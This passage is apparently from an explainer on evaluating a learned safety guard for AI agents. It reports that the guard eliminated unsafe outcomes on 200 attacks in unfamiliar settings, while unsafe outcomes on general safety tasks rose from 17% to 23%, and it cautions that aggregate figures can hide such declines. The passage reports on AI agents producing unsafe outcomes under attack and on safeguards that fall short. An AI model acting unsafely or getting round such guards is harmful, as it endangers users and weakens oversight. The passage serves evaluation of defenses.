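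Results on new tasks were more mixed. On 200 attacks in unfamiliar settings, the learned guidance reduced unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero and raised task completion from 2% to about 87%. On 100 general safety tasks, which are closer to Dana's case, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23% and task completion fell from 73% to 67%. A difference of six tasks could be due to chance, and unsafe outcomes returned to 17% after the researchers trained the guard on the full stream. But a developer who looked only at the combined results would have seen a large improvement and missed a possible decline on tasks without an attacker.
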